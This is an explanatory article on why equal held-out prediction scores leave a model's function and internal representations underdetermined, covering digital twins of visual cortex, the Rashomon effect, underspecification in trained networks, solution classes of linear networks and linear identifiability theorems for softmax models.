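# Why held-out prediction accuracy does not determine a model's internal representations, and what probing adds

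## Test scores, functions and internal representations

Held-out prediction accuracy measures how well a model predicts data not used to train it. It is the standard way to judge predictive models in machine learning and in the sciences that use its tools. A model's internal representation is the pattern of activity that an input produces inside the model on the way to a prediction. Accuracy does not determine this representation, because two models can score equally well, and even give the same answer to every possible input, while one carries information that the other lacks or both carry the same information in different arrangements. Probing, in the broad sense, means measuring this internal activity directly.

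*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a network that accurately predicts the result of an experiment may be useful even when scientists cannot explain how it does so, but adds that deep scientific understanding takes more than prediction. A model's internal representations matter when someone uses the model as evidence about how something works, but not when they only want its predictions.

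The clearest cases come from neuroscience, where researchers train a model called a digital twin to predict the recorded responses of a piece of brain tissue. They can then run experiments on the model that would take too long with an animal. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) showed monkeys between 7,500 and 15,000 different images in a session, then used their twins to predict the responses to 1.2 million. They relied on a neuron's twin only if its predictions for held-out images correlated above 0.4 with the neuron's average recorded response. They wanted to know which images excite a neuron and which suppress it. Because this question is about the neuron's response to a given image, a held-out score is reasonable evidence that the twin can answer it.

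A model's internal representations matter when researchers use it to study how the cortex produces its responses, rather than just to predict them. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, used their model of mouse visual cortex to study anatomy and connectivity. From the model they took a "functional barcode" for each neuron, a list of numbers that describes how the neuron responds to what the animal sees. But Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, warn that "prediction accuracy underdetermines representation". If two models predict equally well but differ internally, a hypothesis about the brain based on one model's representations may reflect the choice of model more than the brain. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, recall the example of Ptolemy's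 astronomy, which used epicycles, small circles riding on larger ones, to predict the motions of the planets accurately despite resting on a false theory of the heavens.

People who assess AI systems have the same problem, with higher stakes. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine two models that behave identically, although one computes its answers soundly and the other relies on brittle shortcuts. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. The gap is wide enough that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output.

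The test score is still useful. An adequate explanation should predict well, so poor predictions count against a theory, and ranking models by accuracy can suggest which of their properties to study more closely. *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (2025), which describes a contest in predicting brain responses to films, makes both points but also holds that prediction and explanation do not imply each other.

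### What a score measures

Training sets a model's adjustable numbers, its parameters, so that its predictions fit a collection of examples, the training data. Testing the model on those same examples would be a mistake. *Cross-validation*, in the manual for the software library scikit-learn, describes the extreme case of a model that only repeats the labels it has seen, which gets a perfect score on those examples and is useless on anything new. This is called overfitting. The usual precaution is to set aside part of the data before training and test only on that part, the held-out data.

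Three scores come up often. One is the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the predictions rise and fall with the true values, on a scale from −1 to 1. It doesn't depend on the overall size of the predictions, so doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged.

R² does take size into account. It compares the model's squared errors with those of a constant guess at the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

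Here y is a true value, ŷ the prediction for it and ȳ the average of the true values. R² is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for a model that does worse than always guessing the average. In scikit-learn's example for *sklearn.metrics.r2_score*, the true values are 3, −0.5, 2 and 7 and the predictions are 2.5, 0, 2 and 8. The squared errors add up to 1.5 and the squared distances of the true values from their average add up to about 29.2, so R² is 0.948. If the model had predicted exactly double each true value, the correlation between its predictions and the true values would have been 1, but R² would have been about −1.1.

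The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what happened. For counts, such as the number of times a neuron fires, a common version assumes a Poisson distribution whose mean is the predicted rate. Each observation then contributes y log ŷ − ŷ, where y is the observed count and ŷ is the predicted rate, plus a term that is the same for every model. If a neuron fires 3 times, then leaving out that shared term, a prediction of 3 scores about 0.30, a prediction of 6 about −0.62, and a prediction of 1 exactly −1.

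Such a formula loses a lot of detail by reducing the results to one number. Lima and colleagues, for instance, calculate correlations within stretches of 100 samples for each neuron, average over the stretches and then average over the neurons. The final average doesn't show which neurons the model predicted poorly, or when.

All these formulas also take the same two inputs, true values and predictions, so the model's internal workings can affect their results only through the predictions.

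### From input to output

The simplest network with hidden units has two steps, which Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) write as h = W₁x and ŷ = W₂h in *Not all solutions are created equal*. The first weight matrix, W₁, turns the input x into a list of numbers h, each of which is the activity of one hidden unit. The second, W₂, is the readout, which combines these activities into a prediction ŷ. Models used in practice have more layers, with nonlinear functions between them, but the same terms apply. For example, the digital twins that Lima and colleagues study end in 512 hidden units, and a readout with separate weights for each mouse uses these units to predict the activity of that mouse's neurons.

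The representation of one input is the list h. For many inputs, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines the representation as a table with one row for each input and one column for each unit. A deep network has one such table per layer, so a claim about its representation should specify the layer and the inputs.

A model's function is its mapping from every possible input to an output, including inputs that nobody has tried. The representation and the readout together determine the function, and the function and the test data together determine the score. However, models with the same score can have different functions, and models with the same function can have different representations.

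A test score does not determine which function a model computes, even in simple cases. Suppose the true value is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. A model that outputs only x₁ explains half the variance, for an R² of 0.5 and a correlation of about 0.71. A model that outputs only x₂ gets the same scores, although the two models' outputs differ on nearly every input.

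Inferring a model's internal representations from its test scores takes two steps, first from performance on some set of tests to the whole function the model computes, and then from that function to what is inside the model. Both steps are easy to skip without noticing. For example, one might reason that if a model produces human-like language, perhaps it has internalised grammar, or that if it plays Othello after training only on game records, perhaps it has inferred the rules. Serre and Pavlick describe such hopes and grant that they are sometimes borne out.

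### Four networks with one function

The function a network computes does not determine its internal representations either, as the four small networks in the table show. Each takes inputs x₁ and x₂, has two hidden units and outputs x₁ + x₂. The table's last two columns give the hidden activity for the inputs (3, 1) and (1, 3), which all four networks map to 4.

| Network | Hidden units | Readout | Activity at (3, 1) | Activity at (1, 3) |
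|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (x₁, x₂) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| B | (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) | (1, 0) | (4, 2) | (4, −2) |
| C | (x₁ + x₂, 0) | (1, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| D | (x₁ + x₂, 0.1(x₁ − x₂)) | (1, 0) | (4, 0.2) | (4, −0.2) |

Each network's output is the sum of its hidden units, each multiplied by its readout weight. In A this is 1·x₁ + 1·x₂. In B it is 1·(x₁ + x₂) + 0·(x₁ − x₂), and in C and D the second unit also contributes nothing. All four outputs equal x₁ + x₂ for every pair of inputs, so no test set can distinguish the networks, even if it is larger, comes from an unfamiliar source or is chosen by an adversary. Changing the inputs doesn't distinguish them either, because raising x₁ by 1 raises all four outputs by 1. The same is true of adding noise to the true values. If these are x₁ + x₂ plus random noise of variance 1, each network explains two-thirds of the variance, and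 all four get the same score on any given test set.

The four networks represent the inputs differently. A keeps each input in its own unit. B mixes the inputs but loses no information, since half the sum of its units is x₁ and half their difference is x₂. C loses the difference between the inputs, so (3, 1) and (1, 3) produce the same activity. D keeps that difference at a tenth of its size in B. The networks can differ internally because a readout can undo any reversible mixing of the hidden units, as Braun and colleagues note, and because it can work without information that the output does not need.

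Two networks can also have the same representations but compute different functions. Changing A's readout to (1, −1) makes it output x₁ − x₂ without changing its hidden units. Klabunde and colleagues accordingly treat similarity of outputs and similarity of representations as two partial views of how a pair of networks compare.

To tell A, B, C and D apart, researchers have to examine the hidden units, which they can do in several ways. A linear probe is a separate linear model trained on the frozen network's hidden activity to test whether a chosen variable, such as x₁ − x₂, can be recovered from it. A tuning curve shows how the activity of one hidden unit changes as the researcher varies one property of the input. A geometric measure describes how the activity patterns for many inputs are arranged, such as which lie close together and how many directions they spread over. In an intervention,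 the researcher deliberately changes the hidden activity and observes how the output changes.

### Underdetermination

Philosophers of science say that evidence underdetermines an answer when it fits several incompatible answers equally well. *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* (2023), Kyle Stanford's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens with the example of someone who has spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The bill rules out six oranges, but it is consistent with one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, and several other combinations. Further study of the bill cannot narrow these down, but looking in the basket can.

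A network's outputs rule out some internal representations. For example, a network whose hidden units carried x₁ and nothing about x₂ could not output x₁ + x₂, whatever its readout. If a network computes the sum, its hidden activity must therefore carry the sum in a form that the readout can use. The outputs do not determine what else the hidden units carry or how the information is arranged across them.

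Many philosophers respond to arguments of this kind by asking to see a specific alternative before they give up a good theory, rather than accepting that some unspecified one might fit the data equally well. That is a fair demand, and A to D meet it to the extent of showing that such alternatives are possible. But they were built by hand, so they don't show which representations training tends to produce.

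The difference between B and C doesn't matter to someone who will only ever use the sum, but a new readout can recover x₁ − x₂ from B's hidden units and not from C's. One might still argue for ignoring the difference, just as one might have no opinion about whether the whole universe is at rest or drifting at a constant speed, since Newton's mechanics makes the same predictions either way. But the difference between B and C can be measured, and the drift of the universe can't.

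The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, hold that two theories that agree on all observations today may disagree on later ones, because new instruments change what counts as observable. A, B, C and D will always be indistinguishable to anyone who sees only their outputs, but recording their hidden units would distinguish them. Such recording is easy in an artificial network, given access to its internals, but hard in a brain. Recording from the hidden units of a digital twin can show whether the twin resembles B or C, but finding out which of them the cortex resembles requires measurements from the animal itself.

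## Why equal scores allow different functions and different representations

Models with equal scores can compute different functions, and even models that compute the same function can have different internal representations. Most of the support for the first claim comes from experiments on trained models, while the second can be shown with algebra.

### A score does not fix the function

A held-out score is an average over one collection of inputs. If one kind of input makes up 1 in 1,000 test examples, a model that gets all of them right scores only 0.1 percentage points higher than an otherwise identical model that gets all of them wrong. Inputs that never appear in the test set don't affect the score. Two classifiers that are both right 84% of the time may fail on the same 16% of the examples, or they may fail on entirely separate ones, in which case they disagree on 32% of the test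 set.

Statisticians knew of this problem long before today's networks. Breiman (2001) named it the Rashomon effect in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses to a crime agree on the facts but tell very different stories. Suppose a statistician wants the best equation that uses five variables out of 30. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and usually many of the resulting equations come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman gave three such equations as an illustration. One shares no variables with the other two, which have only one variable in common and give it weights of −0.6 and −13.2. He found the same effect in neural networks when he trained a small one 100 times on data with three input variables, starting from different random weights each time. The runs produced 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Rudin (2025)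 argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that, because of this effect, people who fit models to learn how their data arose could not tell which model had generated the data.

A "Rashomon set" contains all the models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the size of this set from how often its models disagree on individual inputs. A large set could in principle consist of models that all give the same answers.

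For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On 9,815 held-out examples of the kind they had trained on, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and on average two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples.

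McCoy and colleagues then tested whether the copies would wrongly infer "the lawyer visited the doctor" from "the doctor visited the lawyer". A model that only checks whether both sentences contain the same words will always make this mistake. The copies' accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, where guessing would have scored 50%. Even the best copy had not fully learned the difference between subject and object, but the worst had plainly learned a different rule. Shortcuts like word overlap often work on ordinary examples, so the main score barely reflected this difference.

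D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally strong held-out performance. They showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that such procedures are widespread. In one test, they trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. On ordinary test images, the models averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. On brightened images, however, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

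D'Amour and colleagues argue that if a mismatch between the training data and the new task caused such failures, identically trained models should all fail in the same way. These models failed in different ways. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings, two copies disagreed about 51% of the images on average, compared with 16% of the ordinary test images.

Their simplest example, from epidemiology, is an almost exact tie. In a standard epidemic model, β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the average number of days that person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days and a β of 0.45 with a D of 4 both give growth of 0.2 per day, and more data from the same early weeks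 would not help to choose between them. But about 30% of the population is ill at the peak with the first pair of values, and about 12% with the second. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulations, predicted peaks could differ by orders of magnitude depending on the value of D at which the fitting procedure started.

A much larger test set drawn from the same distribution would not fix this. D'Amour and colleagues also analysed networks whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed, in the limit of infinitely many hidden units and data points. Any two draws of the random weights lead to the same test error. Yet one can choose a small shift of the inputs that roughly triples one network's error and leaves the other's almost unchanged.

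Larger language models may make more similar predictions across random seeds than smaller ones do. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the word probabilities predicted by models that differed only in their seed. The predictions moved apart early in training. Those of larger models then slowly came back together, while those of smaller models never did. Predictions for frequent words converged faster and more reliably than those for rare words, as one would expect if training constrains a model's function most where there is the most data.

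### Twenty vision models and the odd one out

In the cases above, a second test exposed the differences. Researchers who compare models with people or brains often lack such a test, and they treat the model that predicts best as the best account of how people represent what they see. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) checks how well this approach works when the experimenter already knows which model is correct.

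They used an existing set of about 4.5 million human choices. In each trial a participant saw three photographs from a collection of 1,854 and picked the odd one out. To predict the choices from a vision model, Avitan and Golan took the activity X of the model's final representational layer, with one row per image, and multiplied it by a matrix W that they had fitted to the human data. The similarity S of two images is then the inner product of their rows in XW, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. For images a, b and c, the model picks a as the odd one out with probability

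P(a) = exp(S_bc / T) / [exp(S_ab / T) + exp(S_ac / T) + exp(S_bc / T)]

so a is the likely choice if b and c are alike. The number T controls how random the choices are. People are far from unanimous in this task: a participant's choice matches the most common choice of the others only 67.8% of the time. Avitan and Golan set T for each model so that its simulated choices were equally variable.

They then tested whether this method could recover the right model. In each simulation, they generated artificial choices from one fitted model, then fitted a new W for each of the 20 models, including the generator, on part of the artificial data. They tested all 20 on held-out images, and the method succeeded if the generator predicted the choices best. They used each model as the generator with 30 random samples of images, giving 600 simulations per dataset size. Picking a model at random would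 be right 5% of the time.

With a few thousand trials to learn from, the model that generated the data ranked first in fewer than 20% of the comparisons. With 100,000 trials, a respectable number for an experiment, it ranked first in fewer than half, and with 4.2 million, in fewer than 80%. When Avitan and Golan added ten more candidate models, this rate levelled off at about 70%. The errors were systematic. A version of OpenAI's CLIP repeatedly ranked first on data that another model had generated.

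Much of the difficulty in identifying the generator came from W. When Avitan and Golan used the models' own similarities without fitting, or gave W fewer parameters, they identified the generator more reliably, but the models predicted human choices less well. With the full W, several models predicted human choices almost as well as the inconsistency of those choices allows, and no single model was significantly ahead. Giving every model a W of the same size did not make the generator easier to identify, so the number of parameters was not the whole explanation.

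A better explanation is that fitting made the models more alike by moving every model's similarities towards the same human-like arrangement. The models that started furthest away had to change the most. When one of these models generated the data, its rivals tended to do relatively well. This can happen because the generator also had to relearn its W from a limited number of noisy choices, while some rivals started much closer to the target. Generators whose fitted activity spread over more dimensions were also harder to recover.

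Suppose that one model's activity, X′, is a reversible linear mixture of another's, X, so that X′ = XM for some invertible matrix M. The two models can then also get equal scores. If W is the best fit for X, then M⁻¹W gives exactly the same predictions from X′, because X′M⁻¹W = XW. Only the fitting procedure's penalty on extreme weights could separate the two. Real vision models are not exact linear mixtures of one another, but the closer they come, the less a fitted score can distinguish them.

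The percentages depend on which 20 candidates were used. Avitan and Golan also warn that they can't infer from choices between pictures how serious the problem is for brain recordings, which provide many continuous measurements at once. But the contests were easier than real research in one respect, because the candidates included the true model, which they don't in real research.

### A function does not fix the representation

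The same algebra establishes the second premise for a two-layer linear network, where h = W₁x and ŷ = W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, the product Q⁻¹Q is the identity and changes nothing, so one can insert it between the layers:

ŷ = W₂W₁x = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x

The right-hand side describes a new network, with first-layer weights QW₁ and readout W₂Q⁻¹. It has the same output as the original for every x, but its hidden activity is Qh instead of h.

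Multiplying network A's hidden units by an invertible matrix Q and its readout by Q⁻¹ gives network B. In A, W₁ is the identity and the readout is (1, 1). If Q has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the new hidden units are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, as in B. Q⁻¹ has the rows (½, ½) and (½, −½), so the new readout is (½ + ½, ½ − ½) = (1, 0), which is also B's. Changing the second row of Q to (0.1, −0.1) gives network D. Network C can't be obtained from A this way, because the second row would have to be (0, 0) and Q would then have no inverse.

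Invertible matrices can't turn A into every other solution. They preserve the number of independent directions in the hidden layer, as Braun and colleagues note, and A has two while C, which also computes the sum, has one. To cover such cases, Braun and colleagues derived equations for every set of weights that gives a two-layer linear network the lowest possible training error, provided its hidden layer is not too narrow.

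### Four classes of solution

They sort these solutions into four classes and compare the classes by their similarity matrices. A similarity matrix shows how alike the hidden activity patterns are for each pair of inputs, measured here by inner products. In network A, for example, the patterns (3, 1) and (1, 3) have an inner product of 3·1 + 1·3 = 6, and each has an inner product of 10 with itself.

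In the table below, X stands for all the training inputs and ‖·‖² for the sum of the squared entries of a matrix.

| Class of solution | What it minimises, given the lowest training error | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing further | Many possible |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖², the size of the overall mapping | Many possible |
| Minimum representation-norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², hidden activity plus readout weights | Unique |
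| Minimum weight-norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², all the weights | Unique |

In the general and least-squares solutions, the hidden layer can carry information that the task doesn't need, as long as the readout ignores it or cancels it out. Minimum-norm solutions exclude this information because the extra activity or weights would increase the norm. In these solutions, the training data determine the hidden activity except for a rotation or reflection, which doesn't change inner products.

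In the example of summing two inputs, the squared weights add up to 4 in network A, 5 in B, 3 in C and 3.02 in D. C is close to the minimum of about 2.83, and would reach it if its first-layer weights were shrunk by about 16% and its readout enlarged to compensate. If the inputs are independent and have a variance of 1, the two minimum-norm classes coincide. Otherwise, each class has its own unique similarity matrix.

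To show how much freedom the other classes have, Braun and colleagues used a task with 16 items, each given to the network as a random list of numbers. The network had to output each item's place in a tree of categories. A pea, for instance, is alive, a plant and a vegetable, but not an animal. They found weights that solve the task and make the hidden activity for the 16 items form a picture of an elephant. This network's similarity matrix has a lot of structure, but it comes from the elephant and is unrelated to the tree. In the minimum representation-norm solution, items that are closer in the tree have more similar hidden activity. In the minimum weight-norm solution, similarity reflects both the tree and the random inputs.

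A clear pattern in a similarity matrix therefore does not by itself show that the network needs this pattern for its task. One would also have to know which class of solution the network belongs to.

### Test error and noise

Braun and colleagues prove that the hidden layer of a two-layer linear network can still carry irrelevant structure when solutions are chosen for the lowest error on a second dataset. The network's outputs, and so its error on any dataset, depend on the two weight matrices only through their product W₂W₁. Even the best possible product can be split between the layers in many ways.

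Robustness to input noise doesn't determine the representation either, because it also depends only on the product W₂W₁. Noise ξ in the input changes the output by W₂W₁ξ, so noise of variance 0.01 on each input adds 0.02 to the average squared error of A, B, C and D alike. The added error does differ between functions, and is smallest when the overall mapping is small. Minimising it singles out the least-squares solutions, but their similarity matrices can still take many forms.

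Noise in the weights is different, because it acts on the layers separately. Let Ξ₁ and Ξ₂ be random errors in the first-layer weights and the readout. The output then changes by

W₂Ξ₁x + Ξ₂h + Ξ₂Ξ₁x

In the first term, the readout weights multiply the noise from the first layer, so larger readout weights increase the term. In the second, the hidden activity multiplies the noise in the readout, so all hidden activity increases the term, including activity that the readout would otherwise ignore. The last term is the same on average for all networks with the same number of hidden units.

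If every weight has noise of variance 0.01 and the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared error rises by about 0.060 in A and B, 0.041 in D and 0.040 in C. No other network with two hidden units that computes the sum does better than C. The error rises more in B because of its second hidden unit, which the readout never uses, and in A because of its larger readout weights. In general, if the noise in the two layers has suitable relative sizes, the added error is proportional to ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² plus a constant. Minimum representation-norm solutions minimise this same quantity, so robustness to weight noise does lead to a unique similarity matrix.

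Braun and colleagues suggest this may help explain why brains and artificial networks so often have similar representations, since connections between neurons fluctuate and common training methods favour small weights. But they present it as an inductive bias, meaning a tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the same data, not as a general principle. Researchers who rely on it have to give a reason to think it applies to the system they are studying.

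### Networks with nonlinear units

Most networks apply a nonlinear function σ to each hidden unit. An arbitrary Q then no longer preserves the network's function, because mixing the units before applying σ usually gives a different result from mixing them afterwards. Some changes still preserve the function exactly, such as reordering the units and their readout weights together. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) explains that this works because σ acts on each unit separately, so reordering the units before or after applying σ gives the same result.

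Three other changes also preserve the network's outputs but, unlike reordering, alter the similarity matrix. In a network that uses the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, one can multiply a unit's incoming weights by any positive number α and divide its outgoing weights by α. This multiplies the unit's activity by α and its contribution to every inner product by α². In a network with any σ, one can duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, which doubles the unit's contribution. One can also add an idle unit with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. It adds a contribution of its own, which need not have anything to do with the task.

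Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They first rearranged its hidden activity for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants, while keeping its predicted digit the same for every image in the training set. The network's exact outputs could still change. A stricter change that kept every output the same also produced a similarity matrix that no longer reflected the digits.

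They then added noise, and the results largely matched the linear theory. Networks with rescaled, duplicated or idle units were as robust to input noise as the original. Noise in the weights raised their test error faster than the original's, though less so with duplicated units, because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. With almost no noise, all versions had the same test error. Other networks had extra weights on combinations of pixels that never vary in the training images. These weights did not affect test error until noise in the inputs activated them.

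*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of function-preserving changes consists of adding, duplicating and scaling the features that hidden units compute. The similarity matrix is a sum with one term per unit, so these operations add terms or change their weights. Every version of the network must contain the features its function depends on, but with enough additional units, the terms for other features can dominate the matrix.

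Theiss and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden units on XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Starting from random weights, the networks reached six distinct solutions, which fall into two families. Both families solve the task, but they compute different functions and their similarity matrices are nearly uncorrelated. The researchers could also move a network's similarity matrix towards that of the other family by adding units, without changing the network's function.

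When inputs consist of many numbers, as images do, a ReLU network's function places almost no constraint on the similarity matrix of its hidden activity. Suppose we have a network and a target similarity matrix for a set of test images, such as one from brain recordings. If there are no more images than numbers in each image, we can typically find a wider network that computes the same function and whose similarity matrix has a correlation with the target as close to 1 as we like. We can also find one whose correlation is as close to −1 as we like. For 100 images, 4,949 hidden units beyond the minimum are enough. Theiss and colleagues don't claim to have covered every function-preserving change, so other changes may allow even more variation. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) describes transformations of deeper networks that change the hidden activity of every layer while keeping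 the function exactly the same.

### Are these only changes of coordinates?

A sceptic could object that these differences are only a matter of notation. That is right for A and B, which are one representation in two sets of coordinates. The matrix Q that turns A into B combines a reflection with an enlargement by √2. The reflection preserves all inner products and the enlargement doubles them, so the two similarity matrices are the same apart from a factor of 2. The individual units of A and B still respond to different things, which matters to anyone who studies units one at a time.

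The reply is weaker for D and fails for C. The table gives the inner product of the patterns for (3, 1) and (1, 3), divided by a pattern's inner product with itself. It also shows how well a linear probe could recover x₁ − x₂ from the hidden activity if each unit had noise of variance 0.01.

| Network | How it relates to A | Relative similarity of (3, 1) and (1, 3) | R² for x₁ − x₂ with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
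| A | – | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| B | Reflected and enlarged | 0.6 | 0.995 |
| C | Information removed | 1 | 0 |
| D | Stretched unevenly | 0.995 | 0.67 |

D contains the same information as A in different coordinates, and without noise a probe could recover x₁ − x₂ from it perfectly. But D's coordinates are stretched so unevenly that (3, 1) and (1, 3) look almost identical, and a little noise hides much of the difference between them. D therefore counts as the same representation as A if we ask only what is recoverable in principle, but not if we ask what a later stage could learn from noisy activity.

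In C, no change of coordinates can recover the difference between the inputs. Idle units can instead add information that the original hidden layer lacked. Some theorems exclude such cases under extra assumptions. For example, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) shows that, under such assumptions, the final layers of models with the same behaviour are reversible transformations of each other.

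The distinction also affects how researchers compare models with brains. They often use a linear fit to predict one system's activity from another's. Such a fit predicts C's hidden units perfectly from A's, but explains only half the variance of each unit in A from C's, although the two networks compute the same function. Braun and colleagues found the same asymmetry using random walks through the possible solutions of a task. How well one network's activity predicted another's depended mainly on which classes of solution the two belonged to, and much less on whether they computed the same function.

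In another simulation, they trained a linear decoder on a network's hidden activity at the start of such a walk and kept using it as the weights changed. The decoder soon failed, even though the network still solved its task. Neuroscientists have observed that the activity evoked by a stimulus can drift over time while an animal's behaviour stays stable, and the simulation shows that such drift need not mean the brain's function has changed.

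### Solutions that exist and solutions that training finds

Braun and colleagues' theorems describe which solutions exist, whatever the learning algorithm, but do not establish how likely training is to reach any of them. Both elephants came from a procedure that searched for weights to produce them. When they trained an MNIST network in the ordinary way, from small starting weights, its similarity matrix did reflect the digits.

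Networks that behave the same way can have different representations even when nobody designed them to differ. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes several networks trained to imitate the same expert's decisions. Formal verification showed that they behaved identically in their environment, but their internal representations differed. A correct explanation of one trained network may therefore not apply to another. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) puts it, such an explanation describes "one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set", and another training run could produce an equally good model that works differently inside.

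## When matching predictions do fix the representation

The four small networks that all compute x₁ + x₂ could differ inside because they had two hidden units but only one output. A language model, by contrast, computes a probability for each of tens of thousands of tokens (the words and word fragments that might come next) from a last hidden layer that typically has only hundreds or thousands of units. This leaves much less room for hidden activity that doesn't affect the predictions. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, then under a fairly mild condition their last-layer representations are the same up to an invertible linear map.

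This is the strongest reply to the argument from underdetermination. Its weak point is the word "exactly".

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem covers models that turn hidden activity into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

Here the embedding f(x) is a list of m numbers, the activity of the last hidden layer for the input x. The unembedding g(y) is a list of m readout weights for the label y. The dot is an inner product, and the sum runs over all labels y′. Many language models and image classifiers have this form.

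Under the theorem's diversity condition, both the embeddings and the differences between unembeddings must span all m dimensions. Only the differences count because, as *Complete or Sparse* (2026) explains, adding the same vector to every label's weights leaves the softmax unchanged. A model with k labels has at most k − 1 independent differences, so it needs at least m + 1 labels. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, can easily meet the condition because it has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer hidden units. A standard ResNet-18 trained to sort images into ten classes cannot meet it because its last hidden layer has 512 units. Ten classes give at most nine independent differences, so the activity can change in at least 503 of the 512 dimensions without affecting any prediction.

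Suppose two models in this family have embeddings f and f′ with the same number of dimensions, the first model meets the diversity condition, and their probabilities agree for every input and label. Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) that some invertible matrix A then satisfies f(x) = A f′(x) for every x.

The proof starts from the logarithm of the ratio between two labels' probabilities. The softmax denominators cancel, which leaves

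log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

where y₀ is any fixed reference label. If the two models' probabilities are equal, so are these log ratios. Now pick m labels whose differences g(y) − g(y₀) are independent, and make them the columns of a matrix L, with L′ the corresponding matrix for the second model. For every input, Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). Since L is invertible, one can solve for f(x), which gives f(x) = A f′(x) with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ. The first model's embeddings fill all m dimensions, and a matrix that lost a dimension could not produce them, so A is invertible too. In effect, the log ratios are m independent measurements of m hidden numbers, which is just enough to reconstruct them.

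Suppose that each of the small networks, instead of outputting a sum, must choose among three labels, and that the log ratios of the second and third labels' probabilities to the first's must be x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Network A, with hidden units (x₁, x₂), can do this with the unembeddings (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Network B can do it with (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and network D, which shrinks x₁ − x₂ to a tenth of its size, with (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 10). Network C can't do it, because it has lost x₁ − x₂. The extra output therefore rules out C but not D, in which the inputs (3, 1) and (1, 3) still have almost the same hidden values.

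*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives a general test for such cases. A model's predictions determine a property of its representation only if that property is the same for every permitted pair of representation and readout that yields those predictions. If the permitted pairs are those that meet the diversity condition, the predictions determine whether a linear probe can recover a variable from noiseless last-layer activity. They do not determine the similarity matrix or the tuning of single units, since an invertible linear map can change both. Without the condition, they do not determine linear recoverability either, because units that the readout ignores can carry any information.

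### Nearly equal predictions

Separately trained models almost never give exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, asked whether the theorem still holds approximately when the probabilities are close. They first measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average over inputs of

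Σ p(y|x) log [p(y|x) / p′(y|x)]

with the sum over labels. It is zero if the models agree, and otherwise tells how much log-likelihood the second model would lose, compared with the first, in predicting labels drawn from the first. They proved that two models can have a KL divergence as small as one likes and still have embeddings that no linear map relates.

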